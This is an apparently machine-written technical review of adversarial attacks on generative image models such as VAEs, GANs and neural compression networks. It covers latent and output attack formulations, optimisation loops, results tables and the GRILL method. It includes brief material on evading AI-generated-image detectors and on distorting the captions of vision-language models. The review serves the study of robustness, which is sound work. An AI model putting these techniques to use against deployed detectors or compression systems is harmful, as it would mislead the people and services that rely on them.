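# Adversarial attacks on generative models and the theoretical limits of adversarial robustness

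## Latent spaces, adversarial perturbations and how robustness is measured

A generative model learns from a collection of data, usually images, to produce new data of the same kind. Many such models produce their outputs from internal codes, which together form a latent space. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a model's output. Researchers first studied these perturbations in image classifiers, networks that assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, and later found that the perturbations could also mislead generative models.

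The main practical question is how an attacker can make a generative model produce the wrong output. The main theoretical question is how robust any classifier can be if its data come from a generative model. Latent space matters to both. An attacker usually succeeds by changing an input's code in latent space, while theorists treat the latent space as a description of where the data come from and derive limits on robustness from its geometry. Below, m is the number of values in an input (for a greyscale image, its pixels) and d is the number of values in a code.

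### Models with a latent space

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into something close to the input. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. For an image x, the encoder outputs d means, μ(x), and d standard deviations, σ(x). The model then draws a code from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that these numbers describe:

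$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

Here ξ is random noise and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder maps z to a distribution over images, whose mean is the reconstruction. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) presented the first attack on autoencoders and compressed each 784-pixel MNIST handwritten digit into a code of 20 numbers.

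Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

In this formula q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, p(x|z) is the decoder's, and p(z) is a fixed prior, normally the standard Gaussian. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises the encoder for straying from the prior. For Gaussians it has an exact form:

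$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero for a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about 2.3 for one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. It therefore keeps codes near the origin and stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. The reconstruction term counteracts this, because the decoder can only distinguish two images if their codes differ. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to the image. After training, drawing z from the prior and decoding it generates a new image.

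A generative adversarial network (GAN) does without the encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A generator g turns a random code into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data:

$$\min_g \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(g(z))\right)\right]$$

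If both players could be any function at all, the game would end with g reproducing the data distribution and D answering ½ everywhere. Actual networks come with no such guarantee, since the game is then neither convex for the generator nor concave for the discriminator, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. A trained generator is only an approximation to its data, and any theorem that treats the generator as the source of the data inherits that gap. (The word "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the networks and not to attacks on inputs.)

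A latent diffusion model places a diffusion model between an encoder and a decoder. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder to compress images. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid of short vectors. They then added Gaussian noise to these vectors and trained a second network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes it over many steps, and passes the result through the decoder once. One version of the autoencoder is trained with a slight KL penalty of the kind used in VAEs.

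### Perturbations, norms and attackers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started the work on classifiers. Given an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier f output l:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \;\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^m$$

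Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. It found a hard-to-see perturbation for every sample they tried on every network. The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. On MNIST, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still received the right label.

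The size of a perturbation can be measured with the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 4/255, the ℓ∞ size is about 0.016 and the ℓ2 size is 28 times larger, about 0.44. An ℓ2 limit of 0.44 would also let the attacker change one pixel by 0.44, which would be easy to see. An ℓ∞ limit allows many tiny changes at once, and these can add up to a large shift in a classifier's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this to explain why high dimension helps the attacker. In an example from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a network recognised a robin with 98% confidence but got the photograph wrong after it was altered within the same limit of 4/255 per pixel.

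Many attacks instead fix a budget ε and look for the perturbation of size at most ε that most damages the output. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can use them to compute which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular wrong result, such as a chosen label or, for an autoencoder, a chosen image, while an untargeted attack is meant to cause any error.

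A successful attack proves that a model is not robust to perturbations of that size, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust, because a better attack may exist. The accuracy that a classifier keeps under attack is therefore only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes.

### Distances in image space and in latent space

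*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that every image is x = g(z), where g is a generator and z is a standard Gaussian code. A classifier f then has three kinds of robustness at x.

$$r_{\text{unc}}(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

$$r_{\text{in}}(x) = \min_{r} \|g(z+r) - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(g(z+r)) \neq f(x)$$

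$$r_{\text{lat}}(z) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(g(z+r)) \neq f(g(z))$$

Unconstrained robustness, r_unc, measures distance between images, and the altered image can be any point in image space. In-distribution robustness, r_in, also measures distance between images, but the altered image must be one that g can produce. Latent robustness, r_lat, measures how far the latent code has to move.

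Unconstrained robustness can never exceed in-distribution robustness. Suppose that g(z+r) is the nearest image to x that the generator can produce with a different label. An unconstrained attacker can reach the same image by choosing δ = g(z+r) − x, and may find a closer one among the images that g never produces.

A toy generator from the same paper maps a single number z to the point (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), so all its "images" lie on a circle of radius 1 in the plane. Suppose the classifier separates the left half of the plane from the right, and the attack starts at (1, 0), where z = 0. The shortest path to the boundary runs straight to the centre of the circle and has length 1, so r_unc = 1. An in-distribution attacker has to land on the circle, which meets the boundary at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Either point is a quarter of a turn from the start, so r_lat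 = 0.25. If the classifier also assigns the wrong class to a tiny region just outside the circle next to (1, 0), the unconstrained robustness falls almost to zero, while the other two values do not change.

What connects the latent distance with the image distance is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Formally it is the smallest L for which ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs. Take F(x₁, x₂) = (3x₁, 0.5x₂):

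- Moving from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) moves the output by 0.3, a factor of 3.
- Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1) moves the output by 0.05, a factor of 0.5.

No direction stretches distances more than the first, so L = 3. Any generator with Lipschitz constant L satisfies r_in ≤ L · r_lat. For the circle generator, L = 2π and the inequality becomes 1.41 ≤ 1.57.

A small Lipschitz constant helps make a classifier robust because it limits how much a perturbation can change the class scores. If no score can change faster than 3 times the size of the perturbation, and the top score leads by 0.6, then no perturbation smaller than 0.1 can change the label. Useful bounds on the constant are hard to get for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the bounds for each layer, which gives a valid but very loose bound. For AlexNet, an image classifier, their bounds for the eight layers with weights run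 from 2.75 to 11, and the product is about 790,000. They warned that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a local constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of one input, can be far smaller and still gives a guarantee there.

A small Lipschitz constant in the generator g works against robustness, because a short move in latent space is then also a short move in image space, whatever the classifier. A general limit on robustness therefore follows from a limit on how far the latent code must move to change the predicted class. The isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast sets grow as their boundaries move outwards, provides that limit.

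### What counts as a successful attack

The formulas above count an attack as successful when the classifier's prediction changes, but other rules are also reasonable. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by what they compare with f(x′), the prediction on the perturbed input. Here, c denotes the true label.

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x).
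- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the prediction differs from the original input's true label.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the prediction is wrong for the perturbed input itself.

Suppose a message is spam only if it contains both word A and word B, and a filter checks only for A. The attacker may delete one word.

| Original message | Deleted word | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
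|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | success | success | failure |
| A and B | B | failure | failure | success |
| A only | A | success | failure | failure |

In the first row, the message stops being spam and the filter correctly lets it through, yet this counts as a successful attack under two of the definitions. In the second, the filter's answer stays the same but becomes wrong. In the third, the filter was already wrong and the "attack" corrects it. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the same question of which input is the adversarial example when one is misclassified and its neighbour is not.

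The disagreement can be large. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the average number of changes an attacker needs for rules of this kind when each word is equally likely to be present or absent. If the classifier requires 100 words and the true rule requires five, changing the prediction takes about 50 changes on average, while reaching an error takes at most six. A perfect classifier has infinite robustness under the error-region definition because there are no errors to reach, but its predictions still change wherever the true label does.

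The three definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. It is usually fair to assume both for imperceptible changes to photographs, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) treats the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice. However, the limit Fawzi and colleagues prove concerns changed predictions, and Diochnos and colleagues observe that a changed prediction need not be a mistake.

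Despite these complications, a classifier's label either changes or it does not, so a researcher can report the percentage of attacks that succeed. Tabacof and colleagues found, however, that a classifier's internal scores shift gradually, in proportion to the distortion of the input, and that the sudden jump comes from the last step, which turns scores into probabilities.

An attack on a variational autoencoder (VAE) has no clear point of success like the change of label in a classifier. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, point out that any perturbation changes a VAE's output at least a little, and that even an untouched input gives different reconstructions on different draws of the latent code. They therefore define a model as r-robust to a perturbation if the output is more likely than not to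 stay within a distance r of the original output. This definition requires choosing a threshold r. Tabacof and colleagues avoided a threshold by running each attack at 100 different settings and plotting the distortion of the input against the distance between the reconstruction and the target picture. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses an image-similarity score, and a good attack leaves the original and perturbed inputs looking alike but makes their reconstructions look different. Comparisons of robustness between VAEs therefore depend more on the choice of measure than comparisons between classifiers, which can use error rate.

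## Attacking an autoencoder through its encoder

An autoencoder can serve as a compression scheme, because a code is usually much shorter than the picture it describes. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes an attack on this use. Two people share a trained VAE. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker who has a copy of the VAE but no access to the transmission puts a doctored picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture, encodes it and sends the code, but the receiver decodes it into something else, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

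The same attack works if someone stores compressed pictures and opens them later. Kos and colleagues mention a surveillance system that compresses its video before analysing it, so an attacker can choose what the system analyses. Neural compression has since become its own research field, and a survey of it, *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), describes attacks that damage the decoded picture, increase the size of the compressed file, or both.

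### Three objectives and one optimisation loop

In each of their attacks, Kos and colleagues start from a source picture x_s (the kitten) and look for a similar picture x* that decodes into something else. They tried three ways of steering the search:

- Classifier attack: the attacker freezes the VAE, trains a small classifier on its codes, and then uses a standard attack on classifiers to find an x* whose code the classifier puts in the target class.
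- VAE-loss attack: the attacker chooses a target picture x_t and computes its reconstruction. The search then minimises the VAE's own training loss, altered so that it compares the reconstruction of x* with the reconstruction of x_t. This is an output attack.
- Latent attack: the attacker encodes x_t to get a target code z_t, and the search brings the code of x* as close to z_t as possible.

For the latent attack, the full problem is

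$$\min_{x^*} \; \lambda\,\|x^* - x_s\|_2 + \|\mathrm{enc}(x^*) - z_t\|_2$$

where enc is the encoder and λ sets the price of distorting the picture. The attacker solves it as follows:

1. Encode the target picture once and keep its code z_t.
2. Encode the current version of x*, measure its distance from z_t, and add λ times its distance from the source picture.
3. Work backwards through the encoder to find how a small change to each pixel would change this total.
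4. Adjust all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and return to step 2.

Kos and colleagues repeated the loop 1,000 times with Adam, a standard optimiser. Suppose λ = 1 and one step brings the code 0.4 closer to the target while moving the picture 0.1 further from the source. The total falls by 0.3, so the step is an improvement. The search settles where moving any closer to the target would add as much to the total through distortion as it subtracts.

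This loop doesn't use the decoder, whereas the VAE-loss attack has to decode x* at every step. The attacker also doesn't need a particular target picture. Kos and colleagues averaged the codes of all the training zeros to get an "ideal" zero, and suggest controlling the style of the result by averaging, for example, pictures with thin strokes.

### Results on digits, house numbers and faces

Most of the reported tests used a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a GAN discriminator, because it gave sharper reconstructions than a plain VAE. The codes had 50 numbers for MNIST, 1,024 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 2,048 for CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces).

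| Attack | MNIST: mean ℓ2 distortion | MNIST: seconds per 1,000 examples | SVHN: mean ℓ2 distortion | SVHN: seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

On MNIST, the latent attack needed the least distortion and time. The VAE-loss attack was similarly successful but took about three times as long. A distortion of 2.96 spread over 784 pixels is about 0.105 per pixel, nearly twice the 0.06 with which Szegedy and colleagues reduced an MNIST classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations did not significantly change the reconstructions.

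The classifier attack was much less effective at controlling the decoder's output than at fooling the classifier. For almost every target digit, it reduced the classifier's accuracy on the codes to 0%, and nearly all of the wrong predictions matched the target. But the decoder often produced something else. Kos and colleagues reconstructed each doctored picture, encoded the reconstruction and classified the new code. When the target was a 4, none of the new codes were classified as a 4, and most of the reconstructions looked like a 5. The classifier can be confidently wrong about codes unlike any it saw in training, and the decoder can't turn such codes into sensible pictures.

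On SVHN, the researchers could not find a setting of λ that made the classifier attack work. The latent attack turned about 85 of 100 pictures into convincing zeros, against about 5 for the VAE-loss attack. The latent attack also distorted the pictures about 19% more, but that seems too little to explain the gap. The count of convincing reconstructions also doesn't show whether the doctored picture still looks like the original digit. In a separate set of 12 SVHN examples, 11 decoded to a zero, but two of the doctored pictures already looked like zeros and another two could pass for either a zero or the original digit.

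The order reversed on CelebA, where the VAE-loss attack gave better results than the latent attack, at a mean distortion of 8.98 compared with 9.78. Most reconstructions from the latent attack still closely resembled the target face. Kos and colleagues judged these results by eye and did not try the classifier attack, because faces have no natural classes.

### Why another group found autoencoders hard to attack

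Tabacof and colleagues, working at about the same time, came to a much less alarming conclusion. Their latent attack has the same form, with a penalty C on the distortion, but for VAEs they replaced the ordinary distance between codes with a KL divergence. If the encoder gives the Gaussian a for the doctored picture and the Gaussian t for the target, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{(\mu_{a,j}-\mu_{t,j})^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2} + \frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2}{\sigma_{t,j}^2}\right)$$

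Dividing by σ² gives more weight to the coordinates where the encoder's standard deviation is small. If the two standard deviations are equal, a gap of 0.5 between the means adds 12.5 to the divergence when σ = 0.1, but only 0.125 when σ = 1. Ordinary Euclidean distance, which Kos and colleagues used, gives both gaps the same weight.

Tabacof and colleagues attacked 25 random pairs of original and target pictures on each dataset, with 100 values of C for each pair, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰. At the small distortions typical of attacks on classifiers, the reconstructions hardly changed. Getting very close to the target took heavy distortion. In between, similarity to the target rose almost linearly with distortion, then levelled off once the doctored picture had essentially the same code as the target. By tuning C by hand, they could find compromises in which the input still resembled the original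 and the output approached the target. MNIST was much harder to attack than SVHN, and VAEs were slightly harder than ordinary autoencoders.

They also tried attacking the output directly, but only managed to blur the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues wrote that this sounded like their own VAE-loss attack, which they had found very successful, but that the other paper did not explain its exact set-up. However, the VAE-loss attack mostly failed on SVHN in Kos and colleagues' own tests, so the two papers disagree less about output attacks than that remark suggests.

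The two groups disagree partly because they measured success differently. Kos and colleagues counted a digit attack as successful if the output was recognisably a zero. Tabacof and colleagues measured the pixel distance to one particular target, so a convincing zero with a different slant would score badly. The groups may also have optimised their output attacks towards different images. Kos and colleagues used the reconstruction of the target, which the decoder can certainly produce, while Tabacof and colleagues describe minimising the distance to the target itself. Blending the original picture with the target always reduces the pixel distance, so minimising that distance could well produce a blur.

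The optimiser may matter too. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied why output attacks stall on modern compression networks. Such a network reproduces almost any ordinary picture, so a small change to the input normally causes about the same change in the output. The attack's gradient therefore points from the source picture to the target, and every pixel moves towards its target value until it reaches the budget. If a source pixel is 0.3, the target pixel is 0.8 and the budget is 0.08, the pixel stops at 0.38 and decodes to roughly 0.38. The output is the source picture with a faint copy of the target on top.

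To get further, the attacker has to find a narrow region of inputs where the network amplifies small changes. In one example, Liang and colleagues ran 500 steps with different fixed step sizes. Steps of 0.005 never reached this region, and steps of 0.01 reached it but were too coarse to settle on a good picture. They solved this by starting with large steps and halving them after each fifth of the run. With this one change, the attack could steer 22 photographs of 768 × 512 pixels towards a chosen target on four compression networks.

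The attack generally needs thousands or tens of thousands of steps, and doctoring one picture can take nearly as much computation as training a small model. On three of the networks, the doctored pictures took up between 6 and 24 times as much space as clean ones, and on the fourth, the encoder failed to finish within five minutes. A sender in the scenario of Kos and colleagues might notice that. The small VAEs of 2016 and 2017 copy their inputs less faithfully than these networks, so the explanation applies to them only by analogy. Still, even a minor detail such as the step size can determine whether an output attack works at all.

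### Measuring the trade-off

The best evidence on the disagreement comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018), which ran both kinds of attack on the same models. Tabacof and Valle had also worked on the 2016 study. The 2018 paper criticised both earlier ways of measuring success. The 2016 plots allowed only a visual comparison. The measure that Kos and colleagues used needs labelled data, and it checks the class of the output but not its appearance.

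Their replacement is the area under the distortion–distortion curve. For each pair of pictures, they ran the attack at 51 penalty values and plotted the results, with the distance between the altered input and the original on the horizontal axis and the distance between the output and the target on the vertical axis. Both axes run from 0 to 1. A horizontal value of 1 means the attacker has changed the input as much as if they had replaced it with the target. A vertical value of 1 means the output has not moved towards the target, and 0 means it is as close to the target as the model's own reconstruction of it.

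An area close to 1 therefore means that the model resisted the attack. If the output approaches the target in a straight line and reaches it at a distortion of 0.4, the area is that of a triangle, ½ × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. VAE codes are random, so each point on the curve is an average over 128 attacks. Each result is an average over 20 pairs of pictures.

The table gives some of the results, with areas multiplied by 100. DRAW is a VAE that builds its picture over several steps, using an attention mechanism to select which part to work on.

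| Model | MNIST: latent | MNIST: output | SVHN: latent | SVHN: output | CelebA: latent | CelebA: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 27 | 35 | 19 | 19 | 31 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 35 | 56 | 18 | 19 | 28 | 24 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 | 29 | 74 | 21 | 81 | 29 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 91 | 69 | 96 | 34 | 97 | 40 |

On the two ordinary VAEs, the latent attack was stronger on MNIST, the two attacks were about equal on SVHN, and the output attack was slightly stronger on CelebA. The CelebA result agrees with Kos and colleagues, but the large advantage they found for the latent attack on SVHN does not appear here. Since output attacks worked reasonably well this time, their failure in 2016 probably had more to do with the set-up than with autoencoders in general.

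DRAW appeared almost immune to the latent attack. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that both its step-by-step construction and its attention mechanism make it more resistant, but the output attack results support this only for attention. Without attention, the 16-step version was about as easy to attack through its output as a fully connected VAE, and on average no harder than the same model with a single step. With attention, it remained harder to attack, but its area on SVHN fell from 96 under the latent attack to 34 under the output attack.

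The paper agrees with Tabacof and colleagues that autoencoders are hard to attack well. No attack reproduced the target convincingly without visibly distorting the input.

### Attacks without a target

An attacker who only wants to ruin the picture does not need a target. Kos and colleagues tried reversing their latent attack so that it pushed the code of x* away from the code of the source. This normally failed, because the distance between codes can keep growing and nothing stops the picture from changing beyond recognition. A fixed budget ε solves the problem. The attacker then maximises either the change in the code or the change in the output:

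$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|\mathrm{enc}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{enc}(x)\| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x+\delta)) - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|$$

where dec is the decoder. Camuto and colleagues used the output version and called it a maximum-damage attack. The name has since become looser: *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) applies it to the latent version, on the reasoning that a code far from the original should decode badly. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing compression networks, compares the decoded picture with the original input instead of with the clean reconstruction. A fixed budget also makes it easier to compare models, which is why *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) adopted one for targeted attacks as well.

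These attacks can help AI-generated pictures evade detection. Some detectors flag a picture as AI-generated if an image generator's autoencoder reconstructs it unusually well. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three such detectors in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. They either pushed the codes of fake pictures away from their original values or directly increased the difference between each picture and its reconstruction. Both methods made fake pictures harder for the detectors to tell from real ones, and the attacker did not need to know which detector was in use.

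For small perturbations, *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* uses a simple approximate solution to the latent version. The change in the mean code is roughly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the mean code with respect to the pixels. The best perturbation has the maximum allowed size and points in the direction that J stretches most. In the earlier example (3x₁, 0.5x₂), that means changing only x₁.

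A VAE's encoder produces standard deviations as well as means, so an attack could work through either. Camuto and colleagues passed perturbed pictures to only the part of the encoder that computes the means, only the part that computes the standard deviations, or both. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), most of the damage came through the means.

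However, a larger change in the code does not always do more damage. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* also reports targeted attacks on NVAE, a large VAE with many levels of codes, trained on CelebA. The doctored faces were nearly identical to the originals, with a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. When the attack matched only the top level of codes, the similarity between the clean and attacked reconstructions fell to 0.25. When it matched eight levels, the measured change in the codes was about three times as large, perhaps partly because more codes were compared, but the similarity fell only to 0.46. The lower levels seem to hold fine details, which have little effect on what the picture shows.

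### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example of attacks that failed only because the search was poor. They looked for two different pictures that a compression network turns into identical files. A digital signature on one picture's compressed file would then also be valid for the other.

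Their attack alters one picture to bring its code towards that of another. Two standard attack algorithms never produced a match, so anyone who ran only those would have concluded that the networks were safe. One reason they failed is that an unrestricted search tends to turn the doctored picture into the target picture itself, which achieves nothing. Madden and colleagues therefore allowed changes to only one row of pixels in three. With this restriction, the attack succeeded every time on two of the three networks at the three strongest compression settings. At the fourth-strongest setting it succeeded on those two networks in 32% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, and at weaker settings it never did. On the third network it succeeded in at most a third of cases, and only at the two strongest settings. One of the standard algorithms had to stay within a fixed budget and the new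 one did not, although the doctored pictures resembled their sources about equally well in both cases.

In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025, revised 2026), Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues argue that something similar happens to attacks on autoencoders in general. They trace it to the singular values of a network's weight matrices, the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along its main directions. An attacker decides how to change the pixels by working backwards from the output through every layer, and each layer multiplies the gradient by its own factors. A direction with a factor of 0.1 in three successive layers keeps only a thousandth of its gradient. If many factors are close to zero, the attacker gets almost no information about how to change the pixels, and the search stops early.

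A tiny gradient can hide a damaging perturbation only if the network is nonlinear, so that a perturbation with little effect at first can do great damage as it grows. In a purely linear network, the small factors that shrink the gradient would also shrink the perturbation's effect, so a weak gradient would correctly indicate a harmless direction.

Their method, GRILL, is an attack without a target. A network with n layers can be split after any layer but the last, and the part before the split then acts as an encoder. Let D_k be the distance between the clean and attacked signals after layer k, and D_out the distance between the final outputs. GRILL maximises the product

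$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{out}} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_k$$

within a fixed budget. By the product rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_k\right)\nabla D_{\text{out}} \; + \; D_{\text{out}} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \nabla D_k$$

Suppose the gradient of the output distance has shrunk to 0.001, while the gradients at the earlier layers add up to 0.5 in the same direction. If D_out = 2 and the other distances sum to 10, the combined gradient is 10 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.01. Nearly all of it comes from the earlier layers, whose gradients have passed through fewer shrinking matrices. The output distance still matters because it multiplies their contribution. For a clean picture, all the distances and the combined gradient are zero, so the search has to start from a little random noise.

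Simply adding the distances would also bring in the earlier layers, but it would let whichever distance is largest in absolute terms dominate. Dividing the gradient by the product shows the difference:

$$\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{\nabla D_{\text{out}}}{D_{\text{out}}} + \frac{\sum_k \nabla D_k}{\sum_k D_k}$$

Each step therefore depends on the percentage change in the output distance and in the total of the other distances, whatever their scales. When Ramanaik and colleagues removed D_out and kept only the sum over layers, the attack became weaker on both models they tried, and much weaker on NVAE.

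The GRILL paper compares its attack with latent and output attacks on five autoencoders. These include DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model in its decoder; β-VAE and TC-VAE, which are VAEs with modified penalties on their codes; and MAE, a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. In the main tests, each attack had to find a single perturbation that worked on all pictures, and the measure was the average ℓ2 change in the output over 2,000 of them.

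| Autoencoder | Near-zero singular values | ℓ∞ budgets | Extra output change over the strongest earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | in many layers | 0.025–0.05 | 38–57% |
| DiffAE | in the last encoder layer | 0.21–0.30 | 14–16% |
| TC-VAE | none extreme | 0.04–0.07 | up to 12.7% |
| β-VAE | none extreme | 0.04–0.07 | about equal |
| MAE | none extreme | 0.05–0.09 | about equal |

The pattern broadly fits the explanation, since the two models with near-zero singular values show the largest gains. Gradient histograms for NVAE and DiffAE also support it, with gradients from the earlier attacks clustered tightly around zero and those from GRILL spread more widely. TC-VAE fits less well, and Ramanaik and colleagues accept that the method must help in some other way there. Five models are also too few to establish a general rule.

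GRILL's gains are largest on NVAE and DiffAE, but decoding is slow on these two models, so GRILL was compared only with other attacks that work through the encoder, not with output attacks. The results for DRAW show how much that omission can matter. Still, GRILL found more damaging perturbations than the earlier latent attacks within the same budgets, which shows that those attacks had overstated the models' robustness, even if the explanation through singular values is wrong.

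GRILL also distorted picture descriptions from two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, more than earlier attacks did at very small budgets. These tests were preliminary, and only the Gemma 3 results include measurements. On autoencoders, GRILL's advantage over earlier attacks often grew when the model had a defence. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) proposes a defence that adjusts the code before decoding. Against this defence, GRILL caused up to 102% more output change than the strongest earlier attack on NVAE and up to 78% more on β-VAE, where it had shown no clear advantage without the defence.

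## How regularisation changes an autoencoder's robustness

Regularisation can weaken a latent attack by making the encoder less sensitive to changes in the picture or the decoder less sensitive to changes in the code. This usually makes the reconstruction blurrier, because an encoder that reacts less to a picture also keeps less information about it.

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, consider the extreme case of a VAE with almost no noise in its codes. Nothing in training then forces similar pictures to have similar codes, so the decoder can behave like a lookup table in which neighbouring codes stand for quite different pictures and the gaps between them match no training picture. Noise makes this less likely because, if the code for a kitten varies from one draw to the next, the decoder has to turn all the nearby codes into roughly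 the same kitten.

### What the penalties do to the codes

The simplest way to get noisier codes is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the training objective by a factor β:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Setting β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE. For a given decoder, Camuto and colleagues derived the encoder distribution that maximises this objective:

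$$q(z|x) \propto p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$$

The exponent 1/β weakens the evidence from the picture, so a larger β pulls every code towards the prior. Suppose the code is a single number, the prior is the standard Gaussian, and the picture points to a value of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 1, the best code distribution has mean 1.98 and standard deviation 0.10. With β = 10 these become 1.82 and 0.30, and with β = 100 they become 1.00 and 0.71. The noise grows, and the means of different pictures move closer together, which makes the Jacobian of the mean code smaller. Camuto and colleagues report both effects on MNIST. (Captions in their appendix have the Jacobian growing with β, but this looks like a slip, since it contradicts the conclusion they draw from it.)

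The second penalty uses the total correlation, which measures how far the coordinates of the code depend on one another across the whole training set. Let q(z) be the average of q(z|x) over all training pictures. Then

$$\mathrm{TC} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{j=1}^{d} q(z_j)\Big)$$

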